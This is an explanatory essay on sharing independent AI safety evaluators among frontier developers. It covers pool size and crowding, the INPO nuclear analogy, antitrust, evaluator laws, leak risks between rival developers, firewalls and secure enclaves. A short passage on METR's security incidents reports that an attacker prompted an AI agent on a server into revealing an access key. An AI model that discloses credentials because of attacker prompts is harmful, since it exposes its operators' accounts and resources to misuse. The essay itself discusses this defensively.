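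Koivula and Tlaie also want evaluators who work with a single company to rotate after a set period, so they do not become too close to it. Rotation would protect their independence but use up scarce time, because each new team would have to learn the developer's systems from the beginning.

Their plan does not solve the problem of refusal, since a developer could stay out, save tens of millions of dollars, and still read whatever the evaluators published. They suggest that insurers might eventually charge less to developers that undergo credible evaluations, which would in effect subsidize joining, but they concede that this is difficult while the risks are global and liability law is unclear. Until there are enough evaluators to use the money, the fund would also have to choose whose models to test first, and contributions based on capital spending give it no basis for that choice.

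## Developers left outside and who sets the limit

A pool may have more applicants than it can serve well until it can add evaluators. In the worked example, each member did best when the pool had six members, so an industry of seven or ten developers would leave some outside or in a pool of the wrong size. Economists call this the integer problem because the number of pools must be a whole number.

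### Ten developers and a best size of six

Mark Pauly in 1967 and Martin McGuire in 1974 studied when a division of people into clubs is stable, or "in the core", meaning that no set of people could break away, form a new club and all do better. If people are identical and their number divides exactly into clubs of the best size, a stable division exists. Otherwise the people left over will try to get in, and they can often give some members a reason to regroup.

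Suppose there are ten developers. The table uses the same invented figures as before, in millions of dollars a year. Each team of evaluators costs $12 million a year.

| Arrangement | Teams | Net benefit, each member | Net benefit, all developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One pool of six, with four developers outside | 1 | 6.0 | 36.0 |
| One pool of ten | 1 | 5.5 | 54.7 |
| A pool of six and a pool of four | 2 | 6.0 and 5.7 | 58.7 |
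| Two pools of five | 2 | 5.9 | 59.3 |

Capping the pool at six and doing nothing for the other four is much the worst choice, because letting them in would raise the total by 18.7. If the industry can hire a second team at the same price, two pools of five add another 4.7. (With eight developers or fewer, one pool is better than two, because the second team costs more than it saves in crowding.)

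Two pools of five would not be stable, though. If one developer switched pools, it and its five new partners would each get 6.0 instead of 5.9, and the four it left behind would drop to 5.7. Those four could then invite two of the six to form a new pool of six, which would produce 36 in total. They could give the two newcomers 6.1 each and keep 5.95 each, and a different four developers would be left behind.

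No other arrangement would stop groups of six developers from leaving. Every possible group of six would need to receive at least 36 in total, so the ten developers would have to average at least 6.0 each. That requires at least 60 in total, but ten developers can produce at most 59.3.

The pools are only slightly unstable. A developer that switched pools would gain about $67,000 a year, which is probably less than the cost of introducing a new team to its systems, so a contract with a long notice period should keep developers from switching. The shortfall from the ideal total also shrinks as the industry grows, from about 1% with ten developers to about 0.1% with a hundred. *Club goods and local public goods* explains that the difficult case is a population larger than one best-sized club but smaller than two, where a few people can gain at everyone else's expense by forming a club of the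 best size. The textbook compares their position to that of firms in an oligopoly. An industry with ten developers and a best pool size of six fits this case.

An industry of twelve developers could still have trouble forming the best pools. Scotchmer (1997), in *On price-taking equilibria in club economies with nonanonymous crowding*, pointed out that when it matters who the members are, the best groups may need a different mix of people from the one that exists. Suppose the best pool has six developers, including three with the most advanced models, from which evaluators learn most. Twelve developers can form two pools of six, but if only four of them have the most advanced models, at least one pool will have fewer than three. Scotchmer proved that an approximate equilibrium still always exists.

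Separate pools could also lend each other evaluators. *Sharing among Clubs* (1992) analyses two clubs with unpredictable demand that share capacity so that neither has to turn members away. Each club is tempted to provide too little capacity and rely on the other, which the article calls "easy riding". A charge for borrowing reduces easy riding but leads to too little sharing. The charge distorts behaviour less when the club pays it than when the individual member does. Two five-member pools could use a rule like this when three members of one pool released models in the same month.

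### Harm to people in no pool

These totals count only what developers gain. They leave out the harm that an unsafe model could do to everyone else.

Suppose that each developer's evaluation is also worth $2 million a year to the public. The membership size that maximizes total benefit then rises from 15 developers to 18. Adding the three developers reduces the members' combined benefit from $63 million to $60 million a year, but the public gains $6 million a year.

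This assumes that a hurried evaluation protects the public as well as a thorough one. If the public benefit shrinks with crowding at the same rate as the developers' benefit, the best size goes back to 15. A pool of 18 would run more evaluations, but each would catch less. Public benefit is therefore a strong argument against a cap of six, but a much weaker one for admitting every developer that asks. A shallow evaluation could do harm if it persuaded customers or officials that somebody had checked the model properly.

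In an open letter that the AI Evaluator Forum published on 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations wrote that "all" frontier AI companies should embed independent evaluators. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. Some work for organisations that would do the evaluating, such as METR, Transluce and SecureBio, though everyone signed in a personal capacity.

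Under the letter's proposal, each company would host several evaluation organisations covering different risks and give them the same access as highly privileged employees. If each company hosted three six-person teams, each the size of METR's team at Anthropic, six companies would need 108 evaluators and ten would need 180, several times METR's whole technical staff.

The letter's other conditions would shrink the supply of evaluators. One is that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier companies, which rules out some consultants. The signatories did not say which companies should get evaluators first while there are too few, so the letter is better read as a goal for the industry than as a rule for a pool this year.

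### Who would be turned away

Evaluating some developers prevents more public harm than evaluating others. Suppose an evaluation prevents $1 million of public harm a year at each of eight established developers and $6 million at each of two newcomers with weak safeguards. The average is still $2 million per developer. A pool of six established developers would prevent $6 million of the possible $20 million in harm, while a pool of both newcomers and four established developers would prevent $16 million.

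Most ways of filling a capped pool would favour established companies. If the pool admits developers in the order they apply, the newest will find it full. If members vote, they have reason to reject a company with weak safeguards, because its records may be disorganised and take up more of the evaluators' time, and it probably has less to teach about good practice. An auction would favour companies with more money.

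However, the newest developers aren't necessarily the most dangerous. A company two years behind the leaders may have models no more capable than ones that evaluators have already studied elsewhere. It seems defensible to leave out such a company for a while, but not one with highly capable models and poor controls. Admitting members by vote or waiting list doesn't take this difference into account.

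### The nuclear industry's universal club

American nuclear companies considered a similar problem after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when a reactor partly melted down. That year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams to inspect plants against standards that often go beyond the law. INPO explains in its part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) that every organisation licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has been a member continuously. There are now 22. (The NRC, or Nuclear Regulatory Commission, is the federal regulator.)

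The companies wanted everyone to join INPO because an accident at one plant would hurt them all. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, made the same point about newcomers to the industry in an interview, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026). The scholar Joseph Rees called the companies "hostages of each other" in the title of his 1994 book about INPO.

Shared danger of this kind can make even selfish members prefer a large pool. Suppose that each developer outside the pool costs every member $250,000 a year in expected damage to the industry's reputation from an accident there. With ten developers in total, each member of a pool of six gets $5.0 million a year instead of $6.0 million, because four developers remain outside. Each member of a pool of ten still gets $5.5 million, so the members would choose to admit everybody.

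A scandal at one AI developer may hurt the others less than an accident at one nuclear plant hurts other plant operators. The scandal could bring new laws for all developers, but it could also send customers to the developer's rivals, which would offset some of the harm to them. Nuclear operators are less likely to gain customers this way because households usually can't choose which reactor supplies their electricity.

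#### How INPO avoids crowding

INPO has a budget of about $110 million, which would average $5 million per American member if those members paid all of it. Members' dues depend on how many plant sites and reactors they have. INPO has about 375 staff, ten times as many as METR.

Some of INPO's inspectors are employees lent by member companies for 18 to 24 months. These and other visiting staff make up about a third of its technical workforce. In 2025 INPO expected to borrow another 650 people for short assignments. A new member therefore brings inspectors as well as plants to inspect. In the worked example, a developer that brought a sixth of a team would not crowd a pool of six.

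An AI pool could not easily copy this. Developers have many people who could test a model, but an evaluator borrowed from one developer would not be independent, and other developers would not welcome them.

INPO also gives its members unequal attention. Under a policy it revised in 2021, the strongest plants get only routine contact, while a plant in serious difficulty gets a recovery plan and much more help. Place told Gallier that just under 70% of the stations INPO is responsible for are in the lightest category, and that the aim is 90% by 2030. An AI pool could do the same. If it had 48 weeks of evaluators' time for ten developers, it could spend 3 weeks on each of six well-run developers and 7.5 weeks on each of the other four, instead of just under 5 weeks on each.

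This depends on knowing which members are weak. INPO collects the same performance data from every station and reviews it continuously. AI evaluators have no equivalent, and they couldn't find out how much attention a developer needed until that developer let them in.

#### Ratings and pressure

An INPO team gives the plant an overall score from 1 to 5 and reports to the company's chief executive. Members must keep the reports inside their own organisations and may not use INPO's information to gain a competitive advantage.

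The scores still have consequences. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session at an annual conference where chief executives see a ranking from best to worst. The industry's mutual insurer can read the evaluation reports, and the results affect members' premiums. If a company does not respond to criticism, INPO can go to the company's chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership.

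INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) stated that INPO had never needed to suspend a member, and that suspension would make it harder for a company to get insurance. The threat of suspension probably works better because membership is universal, so everyone would notice the only nuclear company outside INPO. In an AI pool with four developers on the waiting list, an expelled company would look much like one that had applied too late.

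INPO did not start with this authority. According to slides on the website of the think tank CSIS, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and a review by senior executives then led to more power for INPO and stricter accountability for members.

In the early 1980s, according to INPO, a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no such shutdowns. Nobody can say how much of this improvement INPO caused, because the regulator was also watching these plants and there were no American operators outside INPO to compare them with.

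#### Where the comparison fails

Nuclear operators have less reason to keep information from one another than AI developers do. Some compete to sell electricity, and they have kept sharing safety information since that competition began. But they mostly share information about how to run a plant, which rarely wins customers.

After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, a presidential commission recommended that the oil industry create a body like INPO. The Oil & Gas Journal expressed interest but listed several obstacles. Oil companies use more varied technology than regulated utilities, would worry about exposing proprietary information, and face more serious antitrust concerns. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* added that only 26 utilities owned America's nuclear plants at the time, while the oil industry had many more companies and projects. The number of AI developers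 is closer to the number of nuclear utilities, but AI is more like the oil industry in its secrecy and competition.

Universal membership is now getting harder even in the nuclear industry. Several companies are competing to sell new kinds of reactor, and some will not talk to INPO until they have non-disclosure agreements, which INPO is negotiating. Place told Gallier that INPO had not communicated much with some of the others, many of which are developing very small reactors. These companies resemble AI developers much more than the old utilities do, because their product is the design.

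A nuclear company also needs a government licence, and the NRC inspects it whether or not INPO does. INPO could aim for excellence because the NRC enforced the minimum. American AI developers need no licence to train or release a model, so a voluntary pool would have no licensing regulator behind it.

Universal membership can also weaken a club's standards, since every member has to accept them. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found this in the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote safety standards for oil companies and also lobbied for them. An industry representative told the commission that the institute's proposed standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator", which almost any operator could meet. INPO, by contrast, does not campaign for nuclear power. Its members help to write its standards, but INPO makes the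 decision, according to the CSIS slides.

### Members, evaluators and governments

The best pool size in the worked example depends on who chooses it.

| Who sets the limit | What they want | Best size if there are plenty of developers | Best size with only ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members who split the cost equally | The most benefit for each member | 6 | 6 |
| Evaluators who can charge whatever members will pay | The largest surplus | 15 | 10 |
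| Evaluators who receive a fixed $2 million from each member | The most income | 24 | 10 |
| A government that counts $2 million of public benefit for each evaluation | The most benefit for everyone | 18 | 10 |

Evaluators who can set any price would choose the membership size that maximizes total benefit, because they could keep the whole surplus. If the fee is fixed, they would admit developers until the last one just broke even. That happens at 24 members, when the total benefit is 36, no better than with six.

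METR takes no payment from developers for its risk assessments and can choose the companies where it expects to learn most or reduce the most risk. That makes it a better judge than the members of who should get a place in the pool. But it depends on developers for access and may favour those that are easy to work with.

Roughly ten companies develop frontier AI, so it hardly matters whether the ideal limit is 15 or 18 members. With so few developers, one would be left out only if existing members excluded it. In practice, it may matter most to keep members from deciding who else can join.

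A government could overrule the members, but it would not necessarily aim for the largest total benefit. Officials might favour domestic companies, or limit a scheme because they have few people to run it.

### Antitrust limits on clubs of rivals

American law restricts how far competitors can keep one another out of a shared service. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court considered a news agency owned by its member newspapers. A newspaper that competed with an existing member faced much harder terms of admission than other applicants, including a large payment and a vote of the members. The Court held that these rules illegally restrained trade. The agency could keep operating, but its members could not use admission rules to protect themselves from competitors.

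The Court was more lenient forty years later. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buying cooperative of about a hundred office-supply retailers had expelled a member without a hearing. The justices held that the expulsion was not automatically illegal, but would be if, for example, the cooperative had market power or sole access to something rivals needed to compete. Otherwise a court should weigh the benefits of the expulsion against the harm, an approach known as the rule of reason.

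An AI pool could cross that line. Six developers might tie up most of the skilled evaluators and then vote to admit nobody else. If large customers or the government expected an outside evaluation, an excluded company could then argue that the pool controlled something it needed. A cap that the evaluators set themselves, based on how many developers their staff could serve, would be much easier to defend. So would a rule that ranked applicants by risk, regardless of which members they competed with.

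Most recent discussion has been about the opposite danger, that fear of antitrust law will stop developers from cooperating at all. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, observed that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only publicly released models, possibly because sharing unreleased ones would have attracted more attention from regulators. The federal agencies had made companies' position less certain in December 2024 by withdrawing their guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

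The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives qualifying joint ventures some antitrust protection. It guarantees that they are judged under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. Felstead thought a well-drafted safety collaboration could qualify, although the act excludes agreements to restrict output. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a specific plan. A pool that plans to cap its membership would be wise to ask before turning anyone away.

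### Laws that require an evaluator

A cap on membership matters more when the law requires an outside evaluation, because a developer left out of the pool may be unable to comply. Developers that sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, except models similar to ones already shown to be safe. If a developer searches early, for instance through a public call, and still cannot find a qualified evaluator, the code lets it proceed without one. The developer must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

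That exception makes sense in a real shortage, but a cap could make it routine, because a developer that applied to a full pool would have written proof that it had tried. Regulators could ask for evidence that the developer had also approached evaluators outside the pool and offered them reasonable access.

Connecticut has the only relevant numerical limit, and it applies to evaluators. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that a law passed in spring 2026 lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five "independent verification organizations" in a multi-year pilot. A certificate from one of them would help a developer in court but not shield it completely. In the worked example, five teams could serve thirty developers at the best ratio, so the limit need not cause crowding. But the law limits the number of organisations, not how many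 staff each has. Five verifiers the size of METR would have far less capacity than five the size of INPO, and if all five were busy, the state could not approve a sixth under the pilot.

Congress is considering a national version, the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced in the House in July 2026. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Those developers could no longer stay out, and a pool could hardly refuse a company that was legally required to join one. If Congress passed the bill before there were enough verifiers, it would need either an exception like the European one or a rule about which developers the verifiers should serve first.

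A shortage of evaluators would have different effects under two other federal proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model, so a queue for evaluation could delay the release, as it did for European medical devices. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. That would cover developers that private evaluators had turned away, but the government would have to recruit from the same small group of people. None of the three proposals had become law by early December 2026.

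AI Frontiers objects to the verifier laws for another reason: developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers. It proposes making developers buy liability insurance instead, so that an insurer that misjudged a risk would lose its own money. The nuclear industry's experience gives this idea some support, since INPO's scores matter partly because of insurance. But insurers would still need people who could assess a model, and a developer that nobody had time to assess might find insurance very expensive or impossible to buy.

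## Why rival developers may not want the same evaluator

Hiring more evaluators relieves crowding, but it doesn't help a developer that doesn't want its evaluator working for a rival. An embedded evaluator can learn how a company trains its models, when it plans to release them and what has gone wrong. Much of this would be valuable to a competitor. It could leak if someone broke into the evaluator's computers or if a member of its staff took a job with the rival. Even an honest evaluator might reveal something by asking the rival a question based on what it had learned at the first company.

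Buchanan's model leaves this out because it assumes anonymous crowding, in which only the number of members matters. That is roughly true of a swimming pool, but OpenAI presumably cares a great deal whether the next member is Anthropic or a company that designs drugs.

Hiring more evaluators does not reduce the risk of a leak to a rival, because that risk depends on how many rivals share the evaluators. A larger staff may even increase the risk, since more people would know each secret.

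Economists have extended club theory to members who differ. In 1977 Allan DeSerpa proposed a theory of "discriminatory clubs" in which members care about one another's characteristics, so the best club depends on who belongs as well as how many. In the 1990s John Conley and Myrna Wooders separated a person's tastes from the person's effect on other members, which they called the person's crowding type. They proved that, under certain conditions, competing clubs can reach an efficient arrangement with admission prices that depend only on crowding type. Such prices are convenient because a club can often see how an applicant would affect its members but cannot see what the applicant wants.

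A developer's products are public, so a pool could tell which applicants compete with its members and charge those applicants more. But the Associated Press lost in the Supreme Court over a rule like this, so a pool that charged the price club theory recommends could get into legal trouble.

### The best size when secrets can leak

In the version of the worked example with one team for every six developers, each developer had a net benefit of 6.0. (The figures are still invented and in millions of dollars a year.) Now suppose that the pool also spends 5 a year on a test suite and splits the bill equally. Suppose too that each rival in the pool costs a member 0.5 in expected harm from leaks. If all n members compete with one another, each gains

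6 − 5/n − 0.5(n − 1).

| Members | Share of test suite, each | Harm from leaks, each | Net benefit, each | Net benefit, all members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 3.33 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.25 | 13.0 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.67 | 16.0 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 10.0 |

The average benefit per member is highest when the pool has three members. Without leaks, the pool would have no best size, because each newcomer would reduce the other members' share of the test suite's cost and the pool would hire enough staff to serve the newcomer. The total benefit peaks at 16, with six or seven members, and with ten members each is no better off than it would be alone.

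Whether a newcomer competes with the existing members matters as much as how many members there are. If a pool of three rivals admits a fourth, each existing member saves 0.42 on the test suite but loses 0.5 to the risk of leaks, so all three are slightly worse off. If the newcomer competes with none of them, each saves the 0.42 and loses nothing. A cap of three would exclude both newcomers, even though the members would benefit from admitting the second. If it were legal, a limit on rivals would work better than a limit on members.

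### Evidence from banks, auditors and advertising agencies

Nobody has measured how much a leak from an evaluator would harm a developer. But companies in other industries have long had to decide whether to share an adviser with a competitor, and the best evidence comes from investment banking.

*Competition and the Structure of Vertical Relationships in Capital Markets* (Asker and Ljungqvist, 2010) is a study of the banks that large American companies hire to sell their shares and bonds. An early draft, *Sharing Underwriters with Rivals* (Asker and Ljungqvist, 2005), used 5,272 share deals and 12,453 debt deals from 1975 to 2003. Few banks served more than one company in the same industry. The proportion of banks with more than one share-issuing client among an industry's largest firms rarely rose above 5–10%.

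Two worries could explain this, and both apply to AI evaluators. A bank with two clients in one industry might be too busy to serve both well, or it might pass one client's secrets to the other. A later draft by Asker and Ljungqvist (2008) also considered conflicts of interest, such as one client trying to take over the other, and reported three tests.

- Bank mergers sometimes left a company sharing a bank with another large firm in its industry. This raised the chance that the company would switch banks by about 30 percentage points. Such cases were rare, however. Of 202 mergers, only 12 involved banks whose large share-issuing clients overlapped, and 19 involved an overlap in large debt clients.
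- Deregulation turned some companies into competitors, such as electricity utilities that had previously served separate regions. These companies did not mind sharing a bank before deregulation but began to avoid it afterwards. If the worry had been a busy bank, deregulation should have made no difference.
- When a rival left a bank, other companies in the industry became keener to hire it. A company issuing shares was about 55% less likely to choose a bank that posed a risk of leaks than one that did not.

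The last test suggests that companies liked a banker who knew their rivals' business, as long as nothing flowed the other way.

Banks were most exclusive in industries with few large firms and in those that relied heavily on intangible assets. The AI industry has few large developers, and their main assets are their models and the methods for training them. So AI developers may be more reluctant to share an evaluator than the average company in these studies was to share a bank.

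The banking history also suggests a drawback to adding evaluators. Starting in 1987, American regulators let commercial banks sell securities again, and large companies used the wider choice to hire several banks each. The banks still served at most one large client per industry. If many more AI evaluators appear, developers might likewise stop sharing them and hire their own. Evaluators would then lose whatever they learn by working at several companies.

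Auditors are a closer comparison in one respect, because the law requires public companies to hire one. Ernst & Young, formed by the merger of two accounting firms in 1989, inherited both Coca-Cola and PepsiCo as clients and gave up PepsiCo, apparently at Coca-Cola's request. Aobdia (2015), in *Proprietary information spillovers and supplier choice*, found that rivals are generally reluctant to share an auditor for fear of leaks. *Sharing Suppliers and Information Spillovers*, a dissertation at the University of California, Los Angeles, reached the same conclusion from auditor mergers and the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. As with the banks, the reluctance was stronger in concentrated industries.

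In *Client Concerns About Information Spillovers from Sharing Audit Partners*, Kang, Lennox and Pandey found that rivals worried about leaks avoided sharing an audit partner, the person in charge of the audit, but were willing to share an audit office. Companies without that worry could get lower fees and fewer errors in their accounts by sharing a partner. An AI pool might therefore reassure its members by assigning different people to each one, without needing a separate organisation for each.

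That reassurance might be partly mistaken. Tian, Yan and Zuo found that pairs of companies with the same local audit office cited one another's patents 6.6% more often than otherwise similar pairs did. Patents are public, so the auditors may have helped clients notice which published inventions mattered without giving away any secrets. An AI evaluator could do the same by showing unusual interest in one published training method, and no confidentiality agreement would cover that.

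Companies' fears of leaks are easier to document than actual leaks. Kleppe (2020), in *Auditor Information Spillovers and Company Operating Performance*, noted that there was little evidence on whether auditors carry operational information from one client to another. But fear alone can keep a developer from joining a pool.

A leak need not hurt the company whose secret gets out. Villas-Boas (1994), in *Sleeping with the Enemy*, analysed whether competitors should share an advertising agency, and pointed out that a competitor may react to what it learns in ways that help or harm the other firm. If one AI developer learns that its rival's next model is six months late, it may feel less pressure to rush its own release, which would help the rival. If it learns instead that the rival is about to release, it may cut its testing short. Either reaction could affect the public, so a leak could matter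 even if it harms neither developer.

Customs about sharing can also change. According to Silk's *Conflict Policy and Advertising Agency–Client Relations*, changes in the structure of the advertising industry have forced agencies and clients to keep revising their traditional emphasis on exclusivity.

Two leading AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, already share an evaluator, METR. This suggests that they fear leaks less than banks' clients do, or that they have few alternatives. They may also protect themselves by telling the evaluator less. In METR's exercise with four companies, lawyers reviewed the companies' answers before METR saw them. A developer that stays in the pool but withholds its records faces little risk of a leak, but it also gets a worse evaluation.

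### METR's safeguards and the price of a firewall

METR's published account of how it handles secrets describes six confidentiality levels as of February 2026, ranging from public information to information restricted to a single project. When a developer gives it access to an unreleased model, the model gets an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they refer to the developer as the "playful-panda lab".

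Only the researchers on an evaluation can run the model or read its output. METR makes a secret copy of its evaluation software for each project, and only the people on that project can open it. New employees practise deflecting awkward questions in a mock interview. The policy also warns about slips that are easy to miss:

- Calendar entries can reveal a project's name on the screen outside a meeting room.
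- Telling someone that METR has no access to a model can reveal, by elimination, which models it does have.
- An employee's forecast on a public prediction market could give away inside knowledge.

These measures amount to a firewall, a set of rules and technical barriers that keep one developer's information from staff working on another's. They helped METR earn a security certification called SOC 2 Type I. For a Type I report, outside accountants check whether a company's controls are well designed on a particular date. For a Type II report, they would also test whether the controls worked over several months.

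A firewall costs something even when it works. Suppose that it cuts the expected harm from each rival in the worked example from 0.5 to 0.05. But suppose too that it stops staff from reusing much of what they build, so that members can share only half the cost of the test suite. Each pays 2.5 for its own part and splits the other 2.5 with the rest. Its net benefit is then

6 − 2.5 − 2.5/n − 0.05(n − 1).

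| Members | Net benefit each, no firewall | Net benefit each, with firewall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3.33 | 2.57 |
| 7 | 2.29 | 2.84 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.80 |

With the firewall, the pool size that gives the highest average benefit rises from three members to seven, but the most a member can gain falls from 3.33 to 2.84. So three developers that already have a pool to themselves would vote against the firewall, while the developers outside would want it. For an industry of ten with only one pool, the firewall is clearly worth having, because it lets the pool admit everyone for a total benefit of 28, compared with at most 16 without it.

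Separate pools would do better than either, if the industry could find enough evaluators to staff them. Ten developers split into pools of three, three and four would gain 33 in total without any firewalls, despite paying for three test suites. This works only if no organisation serves more than one pool, because a shared evaluator would bring the problem back.

The result depends heavily on how much of the test suite members can still share. If they could share 80% of its cost instead of half, the best pool would have nine members and each would gain 4.16, more than in the pool of three without a firewall. The break-even point is a little over 60%. METR's arrangements look favourable to sharing, because most of its staff have access to its methods, tasks and software, and it eventually publishes much of this work. The firewall mainly restricts access to the models and what evaluators learn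 from them.

Firewalls also make staff less interchangeable. If the two teams in the earlier queue example may each serve only their own developers, they can no longer share a waiting list, and the average delay goes back up to six months. With about 25 technical staff, METR cannot easily reserve six people for a single developer.

### A larger target for thieves

An evaluator that works for several developers is also a more attractive target for thieves. During its exercise with four companies, METR held non-public information from all of them at once. To steal the same information from the developers themselves, a thief would have to break into four large companies with much bigger security departments than METR's.

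Adding members to a shared evaluator could make it worth attacking. Suppose an attack costs $3 million and has a 10% chance of success, and each developer's secrets are worth $10 million to the thief. The expected gain is $1 million if the evaluator holds one developer's secrets, which is less than the attack costs, but $4 million if it holds the secrets of four.

Unlike a leak to a competitor, this harm can occur even when the members are not rivals. A thief can sell a drug designer's secrets as well as OpenAI's, so in this respect crowding is anonymous again. The members can also share the cost of defending against theft. If they pay for security that halves the thief's chance of success to 5%, the expected gain from four developers' secrets falls to $2 million. The thief then gives up, until the pool has seven members. A firewall that limits any one break-in to one developer's secrets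 would protect a pool of any size.

METR has had two close calls. The first, which METR (2026) disclosed on 31 August, began in March, when a researcher put an AI-written application on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the application silently switched off its login check. An attacker found the flaw and prompted an AI agent on the server into revealing an access key for public models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 in credits that a developer had given METR for free. METR did not notice at first because it was used to seeing heavy usage and odd error messages.

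In May, hackers who seemed to be after money, and possibly access to frontier models, used AI agents to probe METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. In the same period, METR's public website accidentally exposed a database that was meant to hold results only from non-sensitive models but also contained some output from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The hackers had tried that part of the site in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or read anything private.

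The firewall worked in March because the researcher whose server the attacker entered had no access to sensitive data. It failed in May because sensitive output was in the wrong database, and METR was lucky in who noticed. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal ones and paid consultants to attack its systems. It would have needed some of these measures even with only one developer as a client, so a pool could spread that cost.

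An attack also interrupts work for every developer that uses the evaluator. When METR learned in May that it was a target, it shut down nearly all its public services and cut off its own staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated. If a pool did that in the middle of several evaluations, an attempt to steal from one developer would delay the evaluations of all of them.

A rival could also acquire an evaluator's knowledge by buying the evaluator. Mowshowitz relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. After a sale, any other developer that had let Goodfire examine its models would have had to trust a competitor's subsidiary. A pool's contracts should cover this, for instance by requiring an evaluator to destroy members' information before any sale to a developer, though they can't do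 much about what the evaluator's staff remember.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Information can also reach an evaluator without the developer's approval. By 1 October 2026 OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate independently. The Wall Street Journal reported that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

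OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", it said in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told Fortune all three had shown a pattern of misconduct, and that it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has not said publicly what the sensitive information was.

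The researchers gave a different account in a letter on 8 October and in separate posts. They denied any foul play in their dealings with METR and denied leaking to the press concerns about monitoring the Astra model. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the reason she was given concerned access to an executive's email. She said the company had granted her this access for recruiting and she had asked the IT department to remove it. Balesni had been working with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored, and the letter said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

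Later reporting somewhat favours OpenAI. Security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved channel but said its use was not the only reason it dismissed them. A company with valuable secrets has reason to object to messages it can never check, although many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy.

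Outsiders cannot settle this without OpenAI's evidence. Both sides could be partly right, since someone whose job was to talk to METR could still have told it more than OpenAI allowed. Nobody has publicly accused METR of passing OpenAI's information to a competitor, so the episode is not evidence of the kind of leak between rivals described in the worked example.

The dismissals may still affect how well evaluations work. The three researchers warned that they had made colleagues afraid to speak up, and an evaluator learns less from engineers who fear for their jobs. The researchers also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or narrowing outsiders' access. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR six weeks later, so that work did not end. Several outsiders have since complained about narrow access, but no public evidence connects that to the dismissals.

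Written rules about what employees may tell an evaluator, and through which channels, would protect both the company and its staff. A pool could adopt one set of rules for all its members, so evaluators would not have to remember a different set at each company.

### Testing without seeing the secrets

Evaluators could also test a model without holding anything worth stealing. The simplest way is to work on the developer's own machines and take no files away. METR's team at Anthropic uses Anthropic's equipment, so a thief who broke into METR should find much less about Anthropic than if the team had used METR's computers.

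This doesn't protect the evaluators' secrets from the developer, which can watch what runs on its own machines. A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer's hardware that keeps data encrypted even from the machine's owner, addresses both problems. The developer loads its model into the enclave, the evaluator loads its tests, and both inspect the program that will run them. The hardware produces a signed record of which program ran, and only the results both sides agreed on leave the enclave. The evaluator never sees the model's parameters, and the developer can't train its next model on the test questions because it never sees them.

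Cryptography can in principle do the same without special hardware. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties jointly calculate a result without showing one another their inputs. Both are currently far too slow for long tests of the largest models. Enclaves run at close to normal speed, but researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from them, particularly when they have physical access to the machine. The developer usually has that access, so an enclave in its data centre protects the model better than it protects the tests.

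The signed record can establish that the tests ran on a particular model, but not that this model was the developer's most capable or the one its staff use internally. Evaluators would still need to inspect records or talk to people to find that out.

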